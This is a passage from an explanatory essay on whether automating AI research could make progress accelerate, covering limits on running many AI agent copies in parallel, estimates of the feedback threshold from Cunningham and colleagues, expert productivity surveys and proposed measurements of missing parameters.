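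Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is likely. Replacing people with machines may also bring a large one-time gain, because copies should be easier to coordinate. He is less confident about the copies' variety, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than 100 copies of Einstein. Still, he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

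The limit applies mainly to the number of copies. Trammell notes that faster chips could shorten a chain of computations that must happen in order, so a speed-up would raise the limit as well as increase the amount of work. In that respect, his model supports speed over copies more strongly than the usual formula does.

He suggests an experiment to find the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They would repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far the limit moves.

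A large group uses up the easy ideas sooner, so its agents may look inefficient only because they have reached harder problems. NanoGPT already has this problem. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each, while the best agent in METR's test gained 1.5% in a whole run from the already highly optimised record of March 2026. One solution would be to start every group from the same record and time how long each takes to reach the same target. If ten agents needed ten days and a hundred needed two, the exponent would be 0.7 over that range. METR ran six models separately, so we can't calculate the exponent from its test.

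### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If AI researchers improve AI, they also improve the next generation of AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth because they let the same chips run more researchers. More capable models can do more kinds of research, but without efficiency gains, the same chips can't run more of them. If some tasks still need people, those tasks may eventually limit the overall speed of research, as Amdahl's law would predict.

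In the simplest case, AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Progress then accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Eth and Davidson conclude that it probably does, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop, in which economic growth funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years.

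Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research has reached this point. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has needed a doubling of effort. For progress to sustain itself, AI would have to supply that extra effort.

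They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On past trends, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1$$

where *g*_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *g*_R is the growth rate of research effort, and *ε* is the proportional rise in research effort for each point on the index. (The 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.) Since the first ratio is about 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

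They estimate that the actual figure is at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half.

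Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put AI further below the threshold. The figure also comes from staff who used a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, above the threshold.

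The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to tenfold a year. If nothing else changes, the lower estimate raises the threshold to about 18% and the higher one cuts it to 7%, in which case the feedback would already be strong enough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Trammell also worked on the paper, but its calculation doesn't include his limit on parallel work.

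I would therefore put more weight on the direction than on the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, but they warn that it could stall. If AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the computation, total efficiency can at most double.

### What experts have been asked

Surveys might seem a way round these problems, but the ones that Cunningham and colleagues cite ask about different things.

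| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2025 | Will the growth of effective compute be three times as fast by 2029? | 20% likely (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 8% likely (median) |
| Technical workers, 2026 | How much does AI raise your productivity? | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | How much does Claude raise your productivity? | About 4 times |

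*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and superforecasters are people who have predicted unusually well. The first two groups forecast the pace of the whole field, and a company could get much more from its researchers without coming close to tripling that pace. The workers judged their own output, which people may exaggerate. The Anthropic staff also work for the company that makes the product.

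Other well-known predictions concern whether automation will happen, not how much faster it would make research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Lermen (2026) quotes him as giving the same odds for "no-human-involved AI R&D". A system could meet either description and still work slowly, or be too expensive to run in large numbers. Lermen also cites interviews by Field and colleagues with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Interviews with that many people can gather a good range of reasons, but the sample is too small to establish the value of an exponent.

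### Which numbers are known

The parameters that matter most to the disagreement are among those that researchers know least about.

| Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capability gained from more efficient algorithms | Fairly well measured, from the relationship between computing power and scores |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Several estimates, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year at large scale |
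| Growth in staff and chips | About two- to threefold a year for staff and 3.3-fold for chips |
| How well labour can replace experiments | One attempt to measure it, by Whitfill and Wu, with inconclusive results |
| Research effort gained from more capable AI | Surveys of productivity, but almost no direct evidence |
| Parallelisation exponent for AI researchers | Assumed values from 0.3 to 0.75 |
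| Growth of parallelisation technology | Hardly studied |

There is a little evidence on how many extra copies it takes to make up for a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this using a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. On their figures, a one-point gain on the index is worth 16% to 35% more copies, so a ten-point gain is worth 4.5 to 20 times as many. The study is old and the range is wide, but the estimate suggests that modest improvements in quality can outweigh large increases in number.

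The same figures provide a second check on whether the feedback can sustain itself. If they are right, each point will raise research effort by the required 15% only when companies spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

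Laboratories could measure some of the missing numbers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice as much of both. Suppose a manager expected 1.4 times as much progress from doubling the researchers and 1.7 times as much from doubling both. Doubling both would leave each researcher with as many chips as before, so progress would fall short of doubling because of losses from working in parallel, and the exponent would be about 0.77. The gap between 1.4 and 1.7 would show how much a shortage of chips reduces progress when only the number of researchers doubles.
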